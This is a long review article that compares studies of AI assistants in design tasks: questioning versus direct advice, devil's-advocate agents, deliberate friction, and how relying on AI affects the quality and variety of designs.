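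The two agents differed in more than whether they asked questions or gave advice. Only the advice agent came with the planning document and the drawing board. Some designers spent up to ten minutes on the document alone, which may be why the advice agent's sessions were the longest. Sketching seems to have helped at least one designer, H4, who drew the forces correctly but then entered them incorrectly in Fusion 360. The agent pointed out the mismatch, and H4 fixed the load case and scored 5. The effect of the sketch can't be separated from the effect of the agent's correction.

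The study's advice was also milder than an ordinary chatbot's. The researchers told the person behind both agents to give hints or suggestions and never to tell designers directly what to do. Neither agent could enter the loads or draw the clearances, so the study compared questions with advice that designers still had to understand and carry out themselves.

The gap between support and no support is much clearer. Every unsupported designer scored 1, and only one of the 15 supported designers scored that low. If the 20 scores were shuffled at random among the designers, the chance of all five unsupported designers scoring 1 would be 6 in 15,504. The result also fits the 2023 study, where most designers failed without help.

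It is less clear what helped them, because the people behind the agents knew the task well, compared each designer's entries with the brief, and paid special attention when someone sounded hesitant. The person who asked which side holds the engine had already noticed the reversed load, so the question may have worked as a polite correction. In 11 of the 118 cases, designers responded to an open question with remarks like "Yeah, you are right". S5, whose bracket scored 5, said that a question about servicing the bracket "was basically telling me" to leave clearance for tools.

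If questions work partly as hints, the person or program asking them has to identify the problem first. An AI that can't recognise a reversed load can't hint at it, and one that asks about everything will produce more cases like S3's. A better test would have included an agent that asked sensible questions from a fixed list without seeing the screen. If designers did just as well with that agent, the benefit would come from stopping to think.

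The groups weren't evenly matched, either. Four of the five designers in the expert group were practising engineers or designers, while most of those in the other groups were students. The first author played both the questioning agent and the advice agent, and could have been better at one role. Gmeiner and colleagues say the groups were too small for statistical conclusions about which kind of support was best.

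They still make the more specific claim that questions were about twice as effective as the advice agent at getting designers to reconsider the loads. Of the messages about loads, 41% of questions had this effect, compared with 18% of advice. But advice had more impact than questions when the messages concerned the spaces to keep clear around the bolts. A possible explanation is that designers already know that an engine is heavy and which way it pushes, so a question can prompt them to use that knowledge. Someone who has forgotten that a wrench must reach the bolt may do just as well with a reminder.

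### When the advice is a finished draft

Writing mathematics problems, also an open-ended task, allows a cleaner comparison. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) asked 20 graduate students in computing to invent problems based on two everyday situations. In one, nine friends at a party all shake hands. In the other, a café worker has to give change using only half-dollars, dimes and pennies.

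The students wrote a problem, read two short pieces of feedback from GPT-4o, and then revised what they had written. The feedback was either two questions (Socratic help) or two rewritten versions of the student's problem (direct help). GPT-4o assessed each problem in the same way before giving either kind. Every student tried both kinds of help three times, and the researchers varied the order.

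A rater scored every problem before and after revision without knowing which help the student had received. Direct help raised the average score from 2.13 to 4.08 out of 8, while Socratic help raised it from 2.00 to 2.72. Fourteen of the 20 students improved their problems more with direct help, five improved them more with Socratic help, and one did equally well with both.

| What the rater scored | Scale | Extra gain with direct help | p-value |
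|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and solvable | 0–2 | 0.20 | 0.093 |
| Clear and complete | 0–2 | 0.48 | 0.012 |
| Demands real thinking | 0–2 | 0.28 | 0.093 |
| Novel | 0–2 | 0.27 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0–8 | 1.23 | 0.008 |

The p-values for the four separate criteria are adjusted for multiple testing. Students also took 2.03 times as long to revise after questions as after rewrites (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.26), so rewrites produced more than two and a half times the improvement in about half the time.

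The two studies gave different kinds of direct advice, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of the bracket result. The advice agent in the bracket study could only tell designers what to fix, whereas GPT-4o gave the students rewrites they could copy. The scores after revision therefore partly measure how well GPT-4o writes mathematics problems. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a ready-made rewrite can directly supply clarity and novelty.

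The experiment therefore can't show how much judgment the students used. Some probably deferred to the rewrites. But on average, deferring would have been a good strategy for anyone who only wanted a better problem, and students who ignored the rewrites would often have under-relied.

One student said the direct feedback was "easier to act on" but that the questions "made me think more". On average, students rated the direct version as more practical to use. Their ratings of mental workload didn't differ significantly between the two versions, so the extra time doesn't prove that they thought harder. The researchers had no group that revised without help, and they didn't test whether students later wrote better problems on their own.

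Questions could also help less in this task than in the bracket task, because there was no fact about a real engine for students to remember. A student who had written an unclear problem might read "What exactly should the solver work out?" and agree that it was unclear, but they would still have to do the hard part, finding a better wording, which the direct version did for them.

### A design mentor for charts

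Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, tested DesignMentor, a customised version of ChatGPT for people who make charts and other data visualisations. The assistant starts with questions and gradually becomes more direct. It asks about the user's goals and audience, then discusses what is wrong with the current design. It offers hints and general principles before proposing a solution.

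The researchers based this sequence on how human experts work. They had transcripts of 12 practitioners each consulting both a human expert and ChatGPT about the same visualisation. ChatGPT offered ready-made ideas 73 times but never gave hints, background knowledge or principles to help the person reason. The experts proposed ideas 23 times and gave that kind of help 32 times. They often gave information directly, but they also found out what the person was trying to do.

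In the main experiment, 24 students, researchers and practitioners each brought their own visualisation and a question about it. They spent ten minutes with DesignMentor and ten with ordinary ChatGPT-4o, in varying order. Conversations with DesignMentor had about twice as many turns (6.2 against 3.1), and DesignMentor asked 2.4 follow-up questions per response, compared with 0.7 for ChatGPT.

On five-point scales, participants said DesignMentor did more to clarify their goals (4.28 against 3.32) and made them more aware of their own design decisions (4.16 against 2.92). They also found its feedback clearer and more specific. Scores for helping them identify next steps were nearly the same (3.84 against 3.80). Participants rated DesignMentor as somewhat more mentally demanding, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

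These ratings can't show that the charts got better, because Ahn and colleagues didn't score any finished designs, and a person can feel more aware of a decision and still make a poor one. Some of the paper's figures may also be wrong. The text and a table are inconsistent about whether users or the AI wrote more, and several counts of DesignMentor's supportive behavior are identical to those for the human experts in the earlier transcripts, which suggests a copying error.

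One participant reported using violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, for answers on a rating scale. ChatGPT recommended keeping the plots. DesignMentor asked whether a violin plot suited such data, explained why stacked bars make comparison easier, and mentioned that academic papers often use them. The participant switched to stacked bars and said the process had made the decision easy.

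Stacked bars were probably the better choice, as Ahn and colleagues argue. But the assistant asked a leading question and then recommended an answer. Another participant described DesignMentor as "persuading through a course of interactions". Such gradual persuasion could also make a bad recommendation easier to accept, because people may feel they arrived at it themselves. To test this, researchers would have to make such an assistant argue for some wrong recommendations.

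Many of DesignMentor's opening questions were also clarifying questions. The participant with the violin plots said that the first stage brought out information that should have been in the original prompt. Some of DesignMentor's advantage may therefore have come from having more information about the chart. A fairer comparison would give ordinary ChatGPT the same facts about goals and audience at the start.

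Not all participants wanted a mentor; one said "I just wanted answers" and would rather have had the long discussion with teammates while still designing. Whether participants preferred DesignMentor or ordinary ChatGPT depended on how far their work had come. All of those still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, although, judging by the percentages, there were only about two of them. DesignMentor was also preferred by 90.9% of those developing their visualisation, but 63.6% of those evaluating a nearly finished one preferred ChatGPT.

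Advanced and expert participants leaned slightly towards ChatGPT and beginners towards DesignMentor, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.235). The assistant people prefer may also not be the one that helps them most. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a Socratic chatbot with one that gave long explanations, for instructors who wanted to improve their teaching. The instructors more often said the Socratic one helped them learn, but the version they found appealing wasn't always the one they thought had taught them more.

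### What the engineering classrooms add

A much larger trial took place in a first-year engineering technology course. In *Promoting Design Thinking, Energy Science Learning, and Economic Decision-Making*, Romero, Magana and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 323 students who worked on a solar-powered house shaded by a neighbour's trees. The students used a simulation to try changes, such as moving the panels or pruning the trees, within a budget.

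Each student then had to defend the design to one of two chatbots, assigned by laboratory section. One played a sceptical project manager who demanded numbers and scientific reasons, and corrected misconceptions. The other played a stubborn neighbour who cared about the trees and dismissed technical language.

Students' average score on a five-question test about solar energy rose from 2.90 before the session to 3.30 afterwards. The researchers found no significant difference in learning between the chatbot that demanded evidence and the one that played an emotional neighbour. Students' average rating of their confidence in their design ability also rose, from 3.83 to 4.10 out of 5.

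Neither chatbot mainly gave direct advice, so this result doesn't show that asking and telling work equally well. Both resisted the student's proposal, which makes them closer to assistants that argue against a design. Because every student used a chatbot, the gains may have come from the simulation, the lesson or taking the same test twice. Romero and colleagues think they probably came from the broader activity.

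The trial also provides little evidence about the quality of the houses. Students had already worked on their designs in the simulation before they used the chatbot, and the researchers reported no comparison of the finished houses' energy use. The knowledge test may also have been flawed. One of its five questions, as printed in the questionnaire, is about two house designs but asks which season a line on a graph represents. If students saw that version, the question made no sense.

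*AI-Supported Socratic Tutoring Chatbot in Manufacturing Education* (Verkuilen, 2026) describes a chatbot that is closer to the questioning agent in the bracket study. Small groups of mechanical engineering students at The Hague University of Applied Sciences answered its questions while planning how to manufacture a part. Over five weeks, two observers noticed that students stayed on task and explained their technical reasoning more. The observers also found that wrong output often followed from incomplete information the students had typed in. The study had no comparison group, and Verkuilen offers the observations as ideas to test.

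One other 2026 experiment found that questions worked better, but the designer in it was also an AI. *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems* (2026) paired an AI that planned physics experiments with different AI critics. The planner produced its best plans with the critic that only asked questions. A critic that could state corrections often replaced the planner's reasoning with its own. That could happen with a human designer too, but a human, unlike the AI planner, might also get bored, resent being questioned or have teammates waiting for an answer.

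### When to ask and when to tell

A question can only draw out what the designer already knows or can work out. S3 knew which side of the bracket would hold the engine, but the 2023 designers could not have worked out by reflection that Fusion 360 applies the full load to every hole. They had already asked themselves the question and needed information about the software. Gmeiner and colleagues similarly note, from research on learning, that reflection may help only after people have had enough instruction.

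In the 2023 study, the people helping designers switched between asking questions and giving answers without a script. When a designer was confused about a setting, they often gave step-by-step instructions. When the software had finished generating a design, they asked things like "Is that what you envisioned?", which only the designer could answer. In the Hague course, students who got stuck could also ask the chatbot for worked examples.

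Fixed misconceptions are harder to correct, because neither method worked reliably on them. S1 responded to the question with a defence, and H1 and H5 set aside plain corrections. For H4, seeing a conflict between their own sketch and load case worked. An assistant could try the same with S1 by asking for a drawing of the force's path through the bracket, or by running a quick preview to show that the force has no effect. H4 is a single case, but this kind of evidence doesn't require the designer to take the assistant's word.

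S3's second episode suggests that an assistant should also be careful about questioning work it has no reason to doubt. It could say that it asks everyone to check the loads before running the software, so that the designer doesn't take the question as a warning. If it has checked the load case and found it correct, it could say so. The bracket study tested neither remedy, and its agent could only ask questions, even when S3 was about to spoil a correct setup.

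When to ask a question depends on how serious the later consequences of a mistake would be. People with nearly finished charts tended to want direct feedback, which makes sense if they only need to choose a colour. But questions about finished brackets were sometimes very useful. For example, S2 noticed that a design was structurally weak but didn't know why. The agent asked, "What might be the reasons why the solver generated the shapes this way?", and S2 traced the weakness to a load pointing the wrong way.

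Answering questions takes time, though not always as much as in the mathematics experiment. In the bracket study, designers with the questioning agent worked for about as long as those without support. One of them estimated that only a quarter of the questions had helped and that the rest were a distraction. But each run of the software took 30 minutes, so a question that led a designer to notice a reversed load before a run could save more time than several useless questions took up.

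## Can an assistant that disagrees get designers to reconsider?

An assistant that asks questions leaves the designer to find the fault, but an assistant can also criticize the design directly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested this approach with 45 design students, who redesigned a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. Such a site has to suit residents, city staff and community groups, who often want different things.

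The students first worked alone for 20 to 30 minutes. Each of three groups of 15 then spent about 15 minutes on a different activity before revising their proposals. One group reflected on their work. Another read written prompts that took them step by step through possible conflicts between stakeholders (the people the site affects). The third interacted with an AI agent that voiced stakeholders' objections. The researchers adapted the written prompts from the agent's instructions, so comparing the prompt and agent groups gives a rough idea of what the agent adds beyond the content of its instructions.

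### How the agent objects

The agent works inside Miro, an online whiteboard. While a student fills the board with sticky notes, the agent collects the text, the images and whatever the student says aloud. It then uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to write four objections to the student's proposal, drawing on documents about constructive conflict and examples from professional designers. Each objection names one specific group and one thing the group would dislike. The model is instructed to be confrontational and not to suggest a fix.

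The student tags each objection as useful, not useful or anything else, and throws out irrelevant ones. The student can also place ideas in two frames on the board, "Consensus" for settled ideas and "Command" for ideas the agent should press harder on. The agent then writes four more objections that take these choices into account.

One student proposed using an algorithm to merge duplicate reports of the same problem. The agent objected that residents might feel the merging devalued their effort, and the student changed the plan to add the second resident's name to the existing report. Another student dropped two features that gave priority to very active users after the agent warned of a popularity contest.

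### More editing, but the written prompts did most of it

| Average per student | Reflection | Written prompts | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas deleted | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| All changes | 2.67 | 2.60 | 3.47 |

The groups differed in how many ideas they edited (Kruskal–Wallis test, H = 12.42, p = 0.002). Students edited more with the agent (p = 0.002) or the prompts (p = 0.031) than after reflection, but the agent and the prompts did not differ significantly. About three quarters of the agent's apparent effect on editing also appeared with the written prompts, which are much easier to provide. With only 15 students per group, though, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference between the agent and the prompts.

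The groups also differed in how many ideas they added (H = 9.12, p = 0.010). Students with the prompts added significantly fewer than those who reflected (p = 0.008). Students with the agent were in between and did not differ significantly from the reflection group (p = 0.446) or the prompts group (p = 0.346). The total number of changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.548).

The prompts seem to have stopped some students from developing their ideas. Three students who read them neither added nor revised anything, and another said that wondering whether stakeholders would approve "brought all those ideas down". A specific objection may be easier to act on than a general instruction to think about conflict. Five students with the agent rewrote a total of six ideas, compared with one in the prompts group and none in the reflection group.

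Han and Martelaro sometimes claim more than their results support. They write that students with the agent discarded more ideas than those with the prompts, but the counts were four and three. They also write that these students let go of most of their existing ideas, but the group deleted or rewrote only about ten of 85. Reflection was also a weak comparison, since students in that condition could spend most of the time resting.

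The bigger problem is that nobody scored the finished proposals, so some of the edits may have made them worse. The students' ratings of how well their designs met the goals and served diverse users didn't differ significantly between groups. Students with the agent or the prompts reported reconsidering what makes a design effective more than the reflection group did (5.47 out of 7 in both groups, against 4.00). But all three groups reported little change in the overall direction of their proposals.

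### Ignoring objections and obeying them

Of the 125 tags students applied to the agent's objections, 50.4% were "useful", 26.4% were "not useful", and the rest were "unclear" or labels of their own, such as "disagree" and "fixable". So the students were at least judging the objections rather than accepting them all.

Eleven of the 15 also shielded some of their ideas from further criticism. Several protected the decision to use a chatbot or AI, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks or that good design could deal with the concerns. Reluctance about automation was one of the agent's regular themes, so they were exempting ideas it was likely to criticize. They may have been right, but if the agent's objections were sound, they were relying on it too little.

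Han and Martelaro acknowledge the opposite danger, that designers treat each objection as an item on a to-do list. One student found the points hard to ignore "because they have some validity", but that is true of nearly any objection. A student who adds a feature for every group the agent mentions, without asking how many such residents exist or what drawbacks the feature has for everyone else, is deferring to the AI as much as someone who accepts a finished design from it.

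The agent also has to produce exactly four objections each time, however good the proposal is, so getting an objection is no evidence of a fault, just as praise from a sycophantic assistant is no evidence of merit. Students have to judge each objection on its content. Withstanding the agent's criticism is also only weak evidence that a design is good, because the objections came from a language model and no residents had seen the designs. Some students still felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" this way.

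### Whom should a devil's advocate argue with?

Han and Martelaro's agent is a kind of devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. It challenges the designer's own ideas, but an assistant that challenges another AI's suggestion may be more useful for reducing over-reliance.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from an AI deliberately trained on skewed data. A devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5 argued against either that AI's prediction or the majority of the group. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, while in others it joined the discussion.

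Groups relied on the AI significantly more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against the AI and kept responding to what people said. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. People who worked with the most effective version made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork the lowest, so a company that asked its staff which assistant worked best would probably have chosen a less effective one.

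The setup used for predicting reoffending would be easy to use in engineering design. One assistant would propose a bracket, and another would have to argue against it while the engineers listen. But predicting reoffending is a very different task from designing a bracket, and there is a record of whether each person reoffended.

In a design review, a junior engineer may also see a problem and keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI offered its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior could privately send the AI an objection to reword and post as its own. Juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the researchers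 had designed the feature to protect them.

### Making people stop and think

An assistant can also slow people down without disagreeing with them. Friction is a deliberate delay, gap or demand in an AI tool, meant to make the user think before accepting a suggestion. Much of the research goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression.

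In their experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to do one of three things first: click to see the suggestion, make their own decision, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time without friction and 48% of the time with friction (p = 0.003). For the whole decision, including the replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

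However, friction didn't make people more accurate overall. The table shows rough estimates for 100 meals, based on the reported averages and counting only whether people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | Right when the AI was right (75 meals) | Right when the AI was wrong (25 meals) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| AI without friction | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| AI with friction | 50 | 7 | 57 |

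With friction, people avoided about five of the AI's mistakes but missed about four of its correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test the second difference, which could be chance, but it would explain why the totals are almost the same. If so, friction replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. That can still be worthwhile when wrongly accepting a part is much worse than wrongly rejecting one, as with a bracket on a jet engine, but it isn't for choosing the colour of a button.

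People also gave lower ratings to the designs that worked better, though the average ratings were close. Participants found the versions with friction significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but not more difficult, and the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were small enough to be due to chance. On the full decision, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from friction than others did, but both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient.

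### Friction in open-ended work

The results are less encouraging when people judge a plan or come up with ideas. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before deciding, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both.

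People who looked for assumptions over-relied the least and those who considered changes over-relied the most, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who got no extra questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate judgments than no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), which contradicts the raw ranking. This evidence is a poor basis for choosing a form of friction. Participants found the less effective question more helpful.

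In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop designers from fixating on the AI's first idea, so they deliberately damaged its output. Six designers spent seven minutes on each of four briefs for products to help students. For the first brief, the tool gave normal output. For the second it hid every second word, for the third it showed the words one at a time, and for the fourth it described its idea only as a cryptic metaphor.

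Four of the six participants used at least some of the friction. They picked keywords out of the broken text, thought of their own ideas while they waited, or treated the metaphors as puzzles. One turned a labyrinth into an idea for a game app. The other two mostly resisted. One of them, the kind of user the friction was meant to help, had copied the AI's normal output word for word and rejected all three kinds of friction, saying "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on".

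The other resister gave up at the metaphors, but the reason may have been tiredness rather than the metaphors, because everyone saw the conditions in the same order. The study shows that some designers can get ideas from damaged output, but it doesn't show that they should have to, and it didn't assess whether the ideas were good.

Friction can also come before the AI produces anything. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) asked nine design students to prompt an image generator by typing, by sketching, or by sketching with short tags. Students produced 68 mascot designs with sketching alone and 55 with typing, a difference too uncertain to rely on. The evidence on whether sketching alone affected variety, originality or quality was also inconclusive. But students clearly enjoyed sketching alone less and found it harder to tell the tool what they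 wanted.

The most relevant comparison for engineering has no results yet. *The Impact of Real-Time Additive Manufacturing Feedback and Design Cognition Style* (Dessureault and Patel, 2026) describes a planned trial in which students will design a connector in CAD software while an AI estimates how long the part will take to 3D-print. The estimate will be always visible, hidden until the student clicks, or shown in a pop-up that blocks all work for two seconds whenever the estimate changes by at least 20%.

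The researchers expect forced feedback to influence what students do next, but are unsure whether students will click for feedback when it is optional. The trial was still awaiting ethics approval when they described it. It will record how soon students modify the part after seeing an estimate, but a quick change could be a thoughtful improvement or a reflex. For example, a student who removes material every time the estimate rises may end up with a part that prints quickly but breaks.

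### Does the wording matter?

How an assistant phrases its advice can also create friction. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true, with optional advice in eight rhetorical styles. These included stating the key evidence directly, reasoning through it step by step, asking questions, offering competing interpretations, leaving out the crucial fact, and giving deliberately misleading or absurd advice.

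Accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Direct evidence and step-by-step reasoning helped most. Questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.57), although people spent about 18 seconds longer on each claim with questions than with direct evidence. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, the advice was a question about how Nike and ASICS are connected, which is little help to anyone who doesn't know that Knight co-founded Nike.

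Absurd advice improved accuracy by about 18 percentage points, but this probably doesn't support using assistants that provoke people. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so anything that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. Each style also came with its own five claims, and some styles gave people more information than others, so the effect of the wording alone is hard to isolate.

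Participants most liked the style that surrounded the relevant facts with extra context, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. As with the devil's advocates, people's preferences did not reliably predict which approach helped them.

### When the friction costs more than it saves

A 30-second wait before each suggestion adds up to 50 minutes over a hundred suggestions, which is reasonable if it helps prevent a cracked engine bracket but far too long for choosing a hundred icon colours. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of 24 people who drew up shortlists with an AI that criticised its own suggestions, found that reactions to the criticism depended on the task's urgency and importance, the user's expertise and responsibility, and whether the user could act on the criticism.

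Discouragement is harder to assess. Most students in Han and Martelaro's study enjoyed working with the hostile agent (5.13 out of 7 on average), and one said they ignored the aggressive tone and focused on the information. But another felt that their earlier work was worthless "because they criticize me in every aspect I think of". Someone who feels this way may abandon good ideas along with bad ones. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) make the case for disagreeable assistants in *Antagonistic AI*, but treat consent, context and framing as conditions for using them responsibly. For example, an engineer who asks for a harsh critique before a review is in a different position from one who gets it unasked the night before a deadline.

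Consent means that people can say no, and Kocaballi and colleagues recommend that designers always be able to opt out. But the people who defer most, like the designer who copied the AI's text, may be the first to opt out. None of these experiments both let participants turn off the friction and counted who did. The shielding frame in Han and Martelaro's agent comes closest, and most students used that frame.

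Removing the switch might not help much. One participant in the fact-checking study got so frustrated with advice offering competing interpretations that they "eventually stopped reading the doubtful questions" and relied on the opening statement.

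## What does deference do to the quality and variety of designs?

Making designers stop and think is worthwhile only if accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking makes designs worse. Few studies test this. Most compare people who have an AI with people who don't, and those who have one may accept, challenge or ignore its suggestions. The ship-bracket study made this kind of comparison. Designers with support far outscored those without, but that could be because the suggestions were good or because the designers chose well among them.

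To isolate the effect of deference, researchers would have to give everyone the same AI, then have some people accept all its suggestions while others judged each one. One experiment comes close to this setup.

### Designers who had to accept everything

In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with experience related to interface design to tune three web apps. Each app had five sliders for settings such as text size and advert density, and two goals that could conflict, such as users' speed and accuracy. Participants had up to 20 minutes per app to find three designs with the best possible trade-offs between the goals.

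Participants worked differently on each app. In one, they set the sliders themselves. In another, an optimisation program chose every setting, and they couldn't change its choices. The program fitted a statistical model to the results so far, then picked the next settings to test by how much they might improve on the trade-offs already found. In the third, participants could move the sliders or ask for a suggestion in plain words. When they asked, the program proposed eight settings, and a language model chose the one that best fitted the request.

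The researchers plotted each person's designs on a chart of the two goals and measured how much of the chart those designs matched or beat. People did significantly better when they had to accept the program's settings than when they worked by hand (p < 0.001) or could overrule the suggestions (p = 0.001). The last two conditions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.071). But people felt more in control when they could intervene, and 12 of the 18 most liked the version that let them overrule suggestions.

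In this task, accepting everything led to better designs than being free to object. If the mixed version did worse because people overruled good settings, they were relying on the AI too little. But the language model chose settings to suit the designer's request, not purely to improve the trade-offs, which may explain some of the gap.

The task was also ideal for a program. The scores came from a formula instead of real users, and the formula had a single peak for each goal, which an optimiser can find easily. The two scores also covered everything that counted, whereas a real app can be quick and accurate to use and still drive people away with its adverts. For a jet engine bracket, the equivalent would be a program with every load case right and a brief with nothing missing. Because the sliders were locked, we can't tell from the experiment how often people would have accepted everything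 by choice.

### Trusses and drones

Two older experiments compared designers with and without AI. Neither AI was a chat assistant, so the results are best treated as history.

In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) studied teams whose members designed trusses from separate locations. Some teams had help from a deep-learning AI. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem. The AI improved the work of weak teams before the change, but it hurt strong teams both before and after it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the truss work, teams with AI started ahead of human-only teams but later performed the same or worse.

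The university blames the strong teams' losses on cognitive overload and misplaced confidence. Overloaded teams may be working too hard at judging the AI's suggestions, whereas misplaced confidence may lead teams to accept poor ones. Comparing teams with and without AI can't distinguish between these explanations.

AI doesn't always hurt teams in the long run, either. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI performed and adapted better and explored a wider range of solutions than teams without it when the team itself was disrupted.

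In *When faced with increasing complexity*, Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021) had students from 18 US universities build drones on a computer from batteries, motors and wing-like foils. They analysed the work of 37 students with AI and 33 without. Everyone started from the same basic drone and had two 20-minute sessions to meet a series of increasingly hard objectives. The AI searched a database for drones similar to the student's current one and offered several, each best on a different measure.

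The researchers scored quality by multiplying a drone's range, speed and payload and dividing by its cost. The table shows how far ahead the AI-assisted drones were, in standard deviations. (The first two figures are approximate conversions from another measure of effect size.)

| Objective | Targets | Advantage in quality with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Range or payload alone | 1.2 | < 0.001 |
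| 2 | Range, payload and speed | 1.3 | < 0.001 |
| 3 | Range, cost up to $5,000, and either payload or speed | 0.66 | 0.003 |
| 4 | All four, with cost up to $4,000 | 0.68 | 0.061 |

Nobody met a fifth objective, which was harder still.

Song and colleagues conclude that the AI helped most on the moderately complex objectives, 2 and 3. This holds for how much the drones differed from the starting design, but not for their quality scores. On quality, the AI helped about as much on objective 1, the simplest, as on objective 2. Its advantage on objective 4 was as large as on objective 3 but was not statistically significant, probably because few drones reached objective 4. The statistical tests also seem to treat each drone as independent, although one student could submit several.

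The scoring favoured the AI too, since its database contained drones already optimised for the four quantities in the formula. But the students who used it don't seem to have simply accepted its suggestions. Compared with students working without AI, they spent more of their actions evaluating and managing drones and fewer adjusting the sizes of parts.

### Better than a person alone, worse than the better of the two

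*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, mostly with AI that wasn't generative. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI and adds them to the analysis. The October 2026 results in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) come from 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

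| Person with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means a typical person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update can be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

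The average loss in the second row could come from relying on the AI too little or too much. Suppose an engineer alone judges 50 brackets out of 100 correctly, the AI 80, and the two together 70. The engineer has gained 20 points from the AI, but would have gained 30 by copying it every time. The engineer missed the other ten by rejecting the AI's correct judgments more often than its wrong ones. If the engineer could have scored 80 alone and the AI 50, a joint score of 70 would instead mean that the engineer had accepted too many bad suggestions. In the 2024 analysis, the losses occurred when the AI was the stronger of the two, and pairs gained when the person was stronger. That points towards under-reliance, at least for tasks where copying the AI was an option.

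Design involves both creating things and deciding between them. According to Tong's review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone at decisions, but do well at creating content with it. This may be because creative work leaves more for the person to add. In the 2026 update, AI alone clearly beat people at decisions, while the two were closer at creating. The update also found better results where people and AI split the work, for example by handling different subtasks.

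That is encouraging for an engineer who lets the AI vary the shape of a bracket but checks the load cases without it. But Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that split the work may also differ in other ways. They also pooled speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, so the averages don't predict how AI will affect any particular kind of design.

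### How an example narrows the next idea

Design fixation can lead an engineer who has just seen a bracket with three curved arms to draw one with four and believe the idea came from the brief.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative AI could narrow the range of ideas people consider. Language models tend to produce typical ideas, partly because their training rewards answers that people find familiar. Reading those ideas makes them easier to recall and crowds out others the person might have thought of.

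A designer can fixate on an AI's suggestion without deferring to it. For example, a designer can reject an AI's bracket design for good reasons and still draw a variation on it. Judging each suggestion carefully may therefore protect the quality of a design without protecting the variety of the designer's later ideas.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people to come up with visual ideas. Those with access to an AI image generator stayed closer to an example they had seen at the start than those without access, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original. Fixation could explain this result even if nobody knowingly copied an image.

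### One person's ideas and everyone's

The 2024 experiment measured variety within each person's ideas. That variety can rise while variety between different people's designs falls, or the reverse.

Suppose ten engineers each sketch two brackets alone, and all 20 are different. Then an AI shows them all the same five brackets, and they use those instead of sketching their own. Each engineer now considers five designs instead of two, but the company's total falls from 20 to five. None of the engineers would notice the loss without looking at the others' designs.

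In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who received ideas from a language model wrote better short stories, but their stories were more similar to one another. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), Boussioux, Zhao and Cho describe that study and look for the same loss of variety in websites.

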